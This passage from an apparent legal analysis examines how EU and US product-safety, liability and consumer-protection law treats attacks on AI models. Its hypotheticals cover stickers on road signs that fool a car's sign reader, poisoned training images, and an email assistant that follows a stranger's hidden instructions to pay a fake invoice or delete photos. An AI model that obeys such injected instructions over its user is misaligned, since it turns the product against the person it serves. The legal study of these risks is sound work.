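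Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from changes to a product's functions where this is technically feasible. Retraining can make this difficult, because a retrained model may resist the pattern but also start to mistake dogs for people. The Commission's staff discuss a similar case, in which fixing a security flaw in a PDF reader requires a stricter component that rejects some files the reader used to open. The manufacturer may combine the two changes because it can't separate them, and the same should hold for a retrained model.

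An update that reduces risk without changing a product's purpose isn't normally a "substantial modification", so retraining an old camera's model shouldn't turn the camera into a new product with all the duties that follow. It could if retraining created a worse weakness than it removed, so the company would need to test the new model against old and new attacks before releasing it.

Manufacturers must publish details of a vulnerability once a security update is available, so this duty never begins if no update fixes the weakness. Customers would then depend on the warning in the instructions, which may be much less specific, or on the separate rules for attacks that have already happened.

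Breaches of these main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Reporting since September 2026

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the country's cybersecurity authority, confirms that the duty began on 11 September 2026. It also covers products sold before that date. The deadlines are:

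| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This definition doesn't clearly require a break-in, so the duty is easier to apply to adversarial examples than American anti-hacking law is. If a burglar wears the pattern and the camera fails to alert the owner, the definition seems to fit. Recital 68 is slightly narrower because it refers to a "security breach", but its example is a weakness in identification or authentication. A thief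 who fools a face recognition lock would be a clear case.

The company doesn't have to report the researcher's email about the pattern, because the reporting duty excludes flaws found in good-faith testing. If the company later learns that a burglar has used the pattern, it must report this within 24 hours. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or a media report can start the 24-hour period, and that the duty continues after support for a product ends. Companies don't have to search their old products for past attacks.

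Companies will often find it hard to recognize an attack. A customer may complain only that the camera missed a burglar, but cameras also miss burglars who use no adversarial pattern. Unless the camera kept the footage and someone examines it, the company has no reliable evidence of exploitation and therefore nothing to report.

Poisoning may be reportable before anyone exploits it, because reportable severe incidents include attacks on a manufacturer's development process that could endanger important data or functions. If the company discovers that someone has tampered with the pictures it uses to train its detector, for example, it may have to report the tampering.

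*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU duty with the American concept of "known exploited vulnerabilities". The US government's catalogue of these lists only flaws with a CVE identifier and a clear remedy. Most adversarial examples have neither, so they can't be listed. The EU duty applies even without an identifier or a clear remedy, and the final report can describe a mitigating measure, such as advice to switch on the motion sensor.

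Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the reports themselves are confidential. ENISA will publish trends every two years and can add fixed vulnerabilities to a public database if the manufacturer agrees. Outsiders may therefore wait a long time to learn how many companies have reported attacks on models.

### When compliance also satisfies the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that also falls under Article 15 of the AI Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the product meets the design requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that annex requires. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally states that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

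The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the rule mainly in terms of the first two conditions and notes that accuracy and robustness remain subject to Article 15. For a product with a model, the third condition may matter most. Annex I doesn't mention adversarial examples, so a manufacturer could encrypt its data, control access and provide updates without testing the model. That would not demonstrate the protection against AI-specific attacks that Article 15 requires. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment should likewise consider attempts by unauthorised people to change how an AI system behaves. The rule therefore reduces duplicate paperwork for the manufacturer more than it reduces work on the model.

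As a rule, the manufacturer follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. But many "important" products, and all "critical" ones, such as smartcards, must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure for cybersecurity if the AI Act would let the manufacturer do its own assessment.

The 2026 amendments changed the timing of this arrangement but not its substance. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act should now repeat the rule to make it more visible, and that the relationship between the two laws "should not be affected". Article 15 will now apply to recruitment tools nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin, and to AI in regulated products almost eight months after they begin.

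Article 15 of the EU AI Act no longer directly covers warehouse robots, but the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to new units that connect to a network from December 2027. Under that act, a known printed pattern that hides workers from a robot's camera could be an exploitable vulnerability if an attacker could realistically use it.

### Vehicles

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars because they already have cybersecurity rules, chiefly UN Regulation No 155. The EU has applied that regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

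The regulation doesn't name adversarial examples. Its annex of threats covers matters such as company servers, communication channels, software updates and data stored in the vehicle. But manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and stickers that make a car misread a sign could be one. A manufacturer that left this risk out could argue that the regulation doesn't mention it. It could also argue that the regulation protects vehicles from cyber threats to their electrical or electronic components, while a sticker affects only the sign. The second argument is weak if the attack targets the car's camera and the software behind it, since the regulation also protects the vehicle's functions.

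A national approval authority checks compliance in two stages, often with help from a technical testing organisation. It first examines the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and managing risks during development, production and use. A certificate for this system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type and supplies its risk assessment, a description of its protections and evidence that it has tested them. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment or testing is inadequate. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

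The regulation sets no minimum resistance to altered signs, so much depends on whether the authority's experts think to ask about them. Manufacturers will find it much harder to leave adversarial examples out of the assessment once lawmakers add the planned AI Act requirements to vehicle legislation.

In the best-known vehicle recall over cybersecurity, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States in 2015 to update their software, after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. The attack used conventional flaws, not a model's susceptibility to altered inputs, so the company could fix them with an update.

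### Medical devices

Medical devices are also outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to manage risks, develop software according to the state of the art and set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation doesn't mention attacks on models. The manufacturer of a tumour detector, for example, supplies technical documentation that includes its risk analysis and test results. A notified body, an organisation authorised by a member state to assess products, normally checks this documentation before the device is sold.

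From 2 August 2028, Article 15 of the AI Act will add an express duty to deal with adversarial examples. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Using this power for adversarial examples would be hard to justify, because the Medical Device Regulation contains nothing so specific. The amendments also describe attacks by third parties as one of the AI-specific risks for which the AI Act complements product law.

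In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Applicants must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale. They must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA reviews this evidence before it allows the device on the market and can refuse to accept an incomplete application.

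Section 524B doesn't name attacks on models either, but it avoids part of the difficulty with the EU's word "exploitable". It requires regular updates for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities", and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The manufacturer and the FDA can therefore discuss directly how much risk patients should bear. A weakness in a tumour detector might be acceptable if an attacker could exploit it only after breaking into the hospital's image archive, but might not be if the detector accepted altered files from any outside sender.

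The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. The draft is not binding, but it gives manufacturers reason to expect the FDA to ask about these attacks.

Device makers have also recalled products over conventional security flaws. In 2017 Abbott offered a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. A recall over an adversarial weakness would be harder to complete, because a retrained tumour detector might still be vulnerable to new attacks. The manufacturer might have to restrict how hospitals use the detector or require a radiologist to check every result.

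## Who is liable when an attacked model causes harm

Someone injured because an attacker fooled an AI system will usually seek compensation from the manufacturer, since the attacker may be unknown or unable to pay. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer must pay if the product was defective, even if the company took every care and a criminal triggered the accident. American law can lead to the same result, but it gives juries more room to blame the attacker and often requires the injured person to show how the manufacturer could have designed the product better.

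Suppose a carmaker sells an automated car in Germany in March 2027. A year later someone sticks black and white tape on a stop sign. The car's sign-reading model classifies it as a speed limit sign, and the car drives through the junction without slowing down and hits a pedestrian. Her medical bills and lost wages come to €200,000. The police never find out who altered the sign.

She would probably claim first from the car's keeper and the keeper's insurer, since German law makes keepers liable for most injuries their cars cause, without proof of fault. The insurer may then claim against the carmaker in her place, so the car's safety is likely to become an issue even if she doesn't sue the carmaker herself.

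### Software and its suppliers

The directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The change makes little difference to the carmaker, because a car has always been a product. It matters more to the company that supplied the sign-reading software, because the pedestrian can now sue that company as the maker of a defective component. She can claim the full €200,000 from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

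In 2018, Kumar and colleagues considered a drone that injures someone after its maker took a model from academic researchers, adapted it to other software and ran it on a commercial cloud service. They found no clear answer in US law about who would be liable. Under the directive, the drone maker is liable for the whole product, including components it chose to build in. The researchers are not liable if they released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity.

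### Whether the car was defective

A court must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether the car offered the safety people are entitled to expect. These include how people can be expected to use the car and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to the directive's recitals, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

The test depends on what the public at large may expect, and a careful human driver seems a natural comparison. If the tape covers a tenth of the sign, a driver still sees a red octagon and stops. It would be hard to persuade a court that people must accept less from a machine that replaces the driver. If the vandal had removed the sign, many human drivers would also have driven through the junction, and the pedestrian's case would be much weaker.

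The carmaker may reply that its cars cause fewer accidents overall than human drivers do. A court could take this into account, but a low accident rate doesn't explain why the car ignored a sign a child could recognize. A warning in the manual wouldn't help much either, because the pedestrian never saw it and, according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The car would also be defective if it lacked safety that the law requires, but that would be harder to prove. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't directly cover cars, and UN Regulation No 155 sets no minimum resistance to altered signs. The pedestrian would have a better argument if the carmaker had left altered signs out of its risk assessment. Following a technical standard would count in the carmaker's favour, but a court could still find a defect.

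### Whether an unavoidable weakness is a defect

The carmaker could argue that nobody knows how to build a sign reader without adversarial examples, and that people can't be entitled to expect the impossible. The directive leaves this argument open. Its list of circumstances that courts must consider doesn't include the feasibility of a safer design, but the list is not exhaustive.

Judges have disagreed about the same point under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority*, decided by the English High Court in 2001, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for it. The court held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and it refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections. In 2016 and 2018, other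 English judges held instead, in cases about artificial hips, that a court may consider whether a safer design was possible. These decisions don't bind EU courts, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

The road sign case may not depend on the answer, because the carmaker sells a car, not just a model. Even if nobody can stop the model from misreading some signs, the carmaker can design the car not to rely on a single reading. For instance, the car could compare each sign with a map of known stop signs and slow down when the two disagree. The injury was therefore probably avoidable. A court would have to choose between the two English approaches only if the attack would also have defeated every check the carmaker could have built in.

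### What the pedestrian has to prove

The pedestrian must prove her damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the camera's recording and the results of any tests with altered signs. If the carmaker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the car was defective.

Suppose her expert puts the same tape on a stop sign and drives a similar car past it 100 times. Suppose also that the car misreads the altered sign 70 times, and a clean sign only once. That would be strong evidence that the tape caused the misreading. The expert would have to use the version of the model that was running on the day of the accident, because the carmaker may have retrained it since.

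The claimant may not need to prove that there was an attack. A car that drives through a clean stop sign is at least as unsafe as one that misreads a sign with tape on it, so her claim doesn't depend on why the model misread the sign. This helps if the tape has disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A car driving through a stop sign looks like an obvious malfunction, but the carmaker would argue that sabotage is not an ordinary circumstance. That argument seems weak, because stickers and graffiti on road signs are common.

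If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove that the car was defective, that the defect caused her injury, or both, she only has to show that each difficult point is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and they don't expect a claimant to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. Without this rule many claims would fail, since even researchers disagree about why small changes fool models. The carmaker can contest each presumption with its own evidence.

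### The attacker's part in the accident

The carmaker's liability isn't reduced if someone else helped to cause the accident, and the recitals specifically mention a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the car was defective, the carmaker owes the full €200,000 and can try to recover the money from the attacker, if the attacker is ever found. Only the pedestrian's own fault can reduce the sum. If she stepped into the road while looking at her phone and the court puts her share of the blame at 20%, she gets €160,000.

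Because the rule applies only to defective products, the carmaker will bring up the attacker earlier in the case and argue that the attack was so elaborate that nobody could expect a car to withstand it. That argument would be weak if the attacker had only put some tape on a sign, but stronger if the attacker had projected a calculated pattern onto the sign for a fraction of a second.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect lies in software it still controls or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A carmaker that can update its cars over the internet therefore stays responsible for weaknesses that emerge later, but not for the lack of an update that the owner failed to install. The car in this case was vulnerable to altered signs from the first day, so the carmaker couldn't argue that the defect arose after the sale.

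### Could the carmaker have discovered the weakness?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge that anyone could obtain, not on what the manufacturer knew.

The Court of Justice considered the same defence in 1997 and added that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the court, contrasted research published in English by an American university with research published only in Chinese, in a local journal, by a scholar in Manchuria. The research on adversarial examples is clearly accessible. Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness in 2013, and by 2017 researchers had published attacks using stickers on road signs, ten years before the carmaker sold this car.

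The carmaker would have to argue more narrowly that nobody could have known about this particular arrangement of tape. But the defence requires that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the defect is the car's susceptibility to altered signs, not any one pattern that exploits it. The blood case supports this reading. The court rejected the defence because the general risk was known, even though the blood service couldn't tell which bags carried the virus. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly rejected the defence from a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded because of a tiny crack, since the risk was well known even if nobody could have found that crack.

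The defence also covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, so it doesn't cover a discoverable defect even if nobody can repair it. A carmaker that argues the weakness is unavoidable will probably cite the large body of research on it, and that research shows that the carmaker could have known about it.

The defence could still succeed if the attack was of a new kind. Suppose researchers discover in 2030 that a flickering street lamp can make cars ignore pedestrians, and nobody had reason to suspect this before. The carmaker would have a good defence for an accident in 2029 but a much weaker one for an accident in 2031. Under the recitals, the relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes available while the carmaker still controls the product, for example through updates.

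### Where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, says "after 9 December", but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction changed this to after 8 December. The date of the accident doesn't matter. If a carmaker sold the car in November 2026, the 1985 rules apply even to an accident in 2030, unless an update changed the car so much that it counts as a new product. Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, and many cars last longer than that.

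EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had not become a government bill by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

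The delay could affect people's claims, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. If the accident happened in Austria before the new law took effect, the pedestrian would have to sue the carmaker under the old law. The courts would follow the directive as far as the old law's wording allowed, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

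Countries may also abolish the development risk defence. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that nine countries, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, had kept it in their laws or drafts, while Finland's draft left it out. This difference should matter little for adversarial examples, since the defence will probably fail anyway. Differences in the rules on proof may matter more. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding version of "excessive difficulties", which would make it easier for the pedestrian to rely on that presumption. It is uncertain whether the directive allows this.

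### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped people who sue someone other than the manufacturer, such as a taxi company that kept using the automated car after learning about the tape. The pedestrian could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, to presume that the company's fault caused the AI system to fail. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims depend on ordinary national law.

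*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her answer is incomplete, because the AI Act can lead to a fine but doesn't compensate people who are injured.

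The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for harm caused during testing, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But "putting into service" includes a product's first use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A carmaker that tests a prototype on public roads might therefore be liable, while liability for a test on a private track is more doubtful. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies harm during testing and the division of responsibility between companies as two of the main issues in the debate.

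### The same accident in the United States

In the United States, liability for accidents is mostly a matter of state law, so the result could vary by state. The pedestrian would probably sue the carmaker for negligence and selling a defective product.

Carmakers owe a duty of care to people their cars may hit, so the negligence claim would depend on whether this carmaker took reasonable precautions. Kumar and colleagues point out that there is no industry standard for protection against adversarial examples, so courts have nothing to compare the carmaker's conduct with. Government agencies and standards bodies have since published guidance, but it doesn't settle how well a model must resist attack.

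The lack of a standard makes a claim harder to argue but doesn't defeat it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case from 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboat owners did so. American courts sometimes compare costs and risks instead. A company is negligent, on this approach, if it omits a precaution for which

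cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose that checking signs against a map costs $30 per car. If attacks on signs would lead to a serious injury for one car in 100,000 over its lifetime, and the average injury costs $2 million, the check would prevent at most $20 of harm per car. The carmaker could reasonably leave it out. But the check would also help with signs that are dirty or hidden by a branch. If such signs would cause an injury for one car in 20,000, the check could prevent another $100 of harm per car, and leaving it out would look careless. An injured pedestrian's lawyer should therefore ask what else a safeguard would have prevented.

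If tape on a road sign fools a car's model and someone is hurt, the carmaker will blame the person who put the tape there. Under American law, a later crime can relieve a careless company of liability for an injury, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable or was one of the dangers the company should have guarded against. The injured person could argue that the attack was foreseeable because researchers have demonstrated attacks on road signs for years and vandalism is common. The carmaker could answer that vandals normally have no idea how to fool a model. A jury would usually decide whether the carmaker is still liable.

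Even if the carmaker loses on that point, it may pay less because the attacker shares the blame. Many states let juries divide the blame, and in some of them a defendant pays only its own share. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida divided the blame for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on went through a stop sign that nobody had tampered with and killed a woman standing next to a parked car. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, although the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. If a jury in the pedestrian's case gave an unknown attacker 70% of the blame, she could lose most of her compensation in states where a defendant pays only its own share, whereas under the EU directive she would lose none.

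### A better design

American courts also hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but for design defects many states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. In such a state, the pedestrian would have difficulty proving that a better model was available. Adversarial training would have made the sign reader more resistant to attack, but it might also have caused it to misread more normal signs, and the carmaker could plausibly claim that these mistakes would have injured more people.

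Her lawyer should instead propose a better design for the whole car, one that includes the map check. The check doesn't need a new kind of model, its cost is easy to estimate, and it would probably have prevented the accident. Whether the court compares cars or models could decide the case, so the carmaker will try to limit the argument to the model.

Some states make it easier for her by testing whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which resembles the test in the EU directive. In California, she can also require the carmaker to justify its design once she shows that it caused her injury. The carmaker might claim special treatment for products that nobody can make completely safe, but American courts have mostly reserved this for medicines and vaccines.

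The pedestrian doesn't have to argue that software is a product, because the sign reader is part of a car, but someone who sues the maker of a chatbot does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed after the death of a 14-year-old boy. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case, before any trial, and the parties later agreed to settle, so it gives other courts limited guidance. The case also didn't involve an attacker.

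### Why security cases rarely reach judgment

Musser and colleagues found that US courts almost never rule clearly on who is liable for a security failure. They attribute this to the economic loss rule, warranty disclaimers, the federal rules on who may sue, and doubts about the duty of care. The economic loss rule generally bars negligence suits over purely financial losses. Warranty disclaimers are contract terms in which a seller refuses to guarantee that its product will work properly.

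These obstacles would hardly affect the pedestrian, because she suffered a physical injury and never agreed to the carmaker's terms. They would affect the car's owner, who might want compensation for the resale value the car lost when the weakness was discovered. Jeep owners made a similar claim after the hack that led to Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against them because they hadn't produced evidence that they had paid too much for their cars, and the courts never decided whether the cars were defective.

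Victims of prompt injection are often in a worse position than the pedestrian. Suppose an email assistant follows a stranger's hidden instruction and pays a fake invoice for $5,000. The user has lost only money and has probably accepted terms that limit the company's liability. The EU directive wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also leaves leaks of personal data to data protection law. It would cover a user whose assistant obeyed an instruction to delete family photographs, but only if losing or recovering them caused a financial loss. A user with a free backup would normally get nothing.

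Product liability law therefore offers little compensation for harm from most of the attacks whose success rates developers now publish. It is much better suited to cases involving altered road signs, which appear more often in research papers than in accident reports. Musser and colleagues add that the lack of decided cases has held back the law, since courts develop clear standards by deciding cases.

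### Should liability be strict?

Strict liability avoids the hardest question in a negligence case, which is how much protection a careful company would have provided against a weakness that nobody can remove. The court still has to decide whether the car was safe enough, but it doesn't have to judge the carmaker's research budget or choice of training method. The carmaker knows far more about the risk than the pedestrian, and it can spread the cost among its customers. If attacks caused $10 million of injuries a year and the carmaker sold 500,000 cars a year, it would have to add $20 to the price of each car to cover the cost.

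Strict liability can't encourage a carmaker to repair a weakness in a model that nobody knows how to repair, but it can influence where the carmaker lets its cars drive and how much they rely on one camera. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of a risky activity companies engage in, because they pay for accidents that happen even when they take reasonable care. Under negligence law, the victims bear the cost of those accidents. A carmaker that had to pay for every successful attack might keep automated driving off roads with many pedestrians until its cars could handle attacks better.

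That caution has a drawback if automated cars are safer than human drivers. If higher prices kept 100,000 people in older cars, the liability rule could cause more injuries than it compensated. The size of this effect depends on how much liability adds to the price, and $20 per car is unlikely to deter many buyers.

Insurance is a more serious difficulty. Ordinary accidents happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be. A sticker pattern that fools one car will probably fool every car with the same software, and if someone published it online, hundreds of accidents could follow within a week. Insurers might refuse to cover this risk or charge a high premium, which a large carmaker could afford more easily than a small software supplier. But only the carmaker can respond quickly, by restricting automated driving in all its cars at once, and strict liability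 gives it a strong reason to do so.

Participants in the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues describe thought it was too early for comprehensive legislation on liability for weaknesses in AI, because the law was still poorly understood. That is a reasonable argument against a single rule for all AI products. It is less convincing for physical injuries to bystanders, who can't read the terms, choose a safer model or switch the system off. For them, strict liability seems fairer. A company that buys an email assistant can compare products and negotiate a contract, so there is less reason to let it recover damages without proving fault.

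## Enforcement and guidance in the United States, Britain and China

The United States, Britain and China have no counterpart to Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which names adversarial examples and requires providers of high-risk systems to protect against them. American regulators must rely on a general consumer protection law, and NIST's technical guidance is voluntary. The British government published a detailed but voluntary code of practice in 2025. China's main rules for generative AI don't mention adversarial examples, but chatbot providers must meet numerical pass marks before registering a service.

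### Claims that a product can't be fooled

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, so the FTC can win a case without proving that a claim was false.

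In December 2024 the FTC used this power against IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells face recognition software for home security systems. Most of the case concerned accuracy and bias, but the FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick the system with a photo or video. IntelliVision settled. The final order, which the FTC approved by five votes to none, bars the company from advertising protection against such fakes unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim.

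How much testing a company needs depends on what it claims. If it has tested its system only with printed photographs, it has no basis for saying that masks won't fool the system. A laboratory test under ISO/IEC 30107, with a separate error rate for each kind of fake, would support such a claim much better.

The same reasoning would apply to prompt injection. Suppose a company advertises that its email assistant "blocks 99% of prompt injection attacks". It measured this figure on a fixed collection of old attacks, and its staff know that attackers who adapt their wording succeed half the time. The FTC would have a good case against the company because, although the figure is correct for that collection, customers will think it describes the attacks they are likely to face.

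Musser and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the FTC could charge a company with deception if it praised its model's robustness and the model had foreseeable weaknesses that undermined the claim. The IntelliVision case is close to what they described, though holding up a photograph is a much cruder trick than calculating an adversarial example.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can only obtain an order. If IntelliVision breaks its order, each violation could cost it up to $51,744. The settlement doesn't expose other companies to this penalty. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC can sometimes seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what an earlier order against someone else declared unlawful, but not if that order was made by consent, as IntelliVision's was.

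Deception law also gives companies a reason to disclose little, because the FTC can check a developer's published figures on how often prompt injection attacks succeed, and would find it harder to bring a case against a company that published none. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive, but the FTC would first have to show that the omission misled customers.

### Selling a foreseeable weakness

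If a company makes no claims about security, the FTC would have to rely on its power over unfair practices. Section 5 of the FTC Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, allows it to call a practice unfair only if three conditions are met:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

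Suppose an email assistant that pays invoices sometimes obeys instructions hidden in messages from strangers. If criminals use this weakness to steal $3 million a year from its million users, the injury is probably substantial, even though the average loss is only $3. Users can hardly avoid it, because they can't see the hidden text. The company might argue that users could have switched off payments, but that argument is weak if it sold the assistant as a way to pay bills.

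Whether the third condition is met depends on what the FTC compares. The company will point to the whole product, which may save its users $50 million worth of time. The FTC will point to one missing safeguard, a request for confirmation before the assistant pays anyone new. That step might take up $1 million worth of users' time and prevent most of the thefts. The FTC has the better argument, because it objects to the missing confirmation step, not to the sale of the assistant. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar approach to ordinary data security in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham. It compared the likely harm with the cost of stronger protection, and it didn't accept that the hackers' crime automatically excused the company.

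The FTC has also treated a model's errors as a consumer protection problem when no attacker was involved. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores without reasonable procedures to prevent harm to customers. If a shop can be responsible for failing to control a model's accidental errors, making it responsible for errors that someone causes on purpose would be a fairly small extension. Musser and colleagues had found no such case but thought one was easy to imagine, especially for weaknesses that all machine learning models share and companies can therefore anticipate.

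### Doubts about the unfairness theory

The most serious legal obstacle comes from a case about LabMD, a medical laboratory. In 2005 an employee broke company policy by installing a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed patients' data. The FTC found the laboratory's security unfair and ordered it to set up a reasonable security programme. In 2018 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the order. According to the case summary in Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the order told LabMD to replace its programme with one that met an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without prohibiting anything specific.

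The court assumed for the sake of argument that poor security can be unfair, without deciding the question, and rejected the order anyway. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* points out that a ruling that poor security can't be unfair would have conflicted with the Third Circuit. *Policing Cyberspace*, a legal commentary on the case, argues that the ruling added to the confusion about the FTC's powers. WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018) says that in practice the FTC must define much more precisely which practices are unfair and how they injure consumers, at least in the states that this court covers.

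It is difficult to write a specific enough order about weaknesses in models. An order to make the email assistant "reasonably robust against prompt injection" would be too vague, like the LabMD order, because nobody can say what level of robustness is reasonable. An order never to pay a new recipient without the user's confirmation would be specific enough. The ruling therefore pushes the FTC towards regulating the system around the model, which is also where engineers can do most about the weakness.

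The FTC's own policy is another source of doubt. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews. The agency decided that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation, and that a product isn't unlawful merely because someone could misuse it. It said it would concentrate on fraud and tangible harm to consumers. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power on AI. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* expects the FTC to focus less on speculative harms and more on facts showing that substantial injury is likely.

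The FTC could pursue the email assistant without contradicting its Rytr decision, provided it had evidence of actual or probable losses. The Rytr case concerned customers who might misuse the product, whereas a prompt injection lets an attacker use a product against its customer. A laboratory demonstration of an altered image would be much less persuasive evidence, even if the attack worked every time.

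### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations but declined to say more. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

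On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but a spokesperson didn't name them. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

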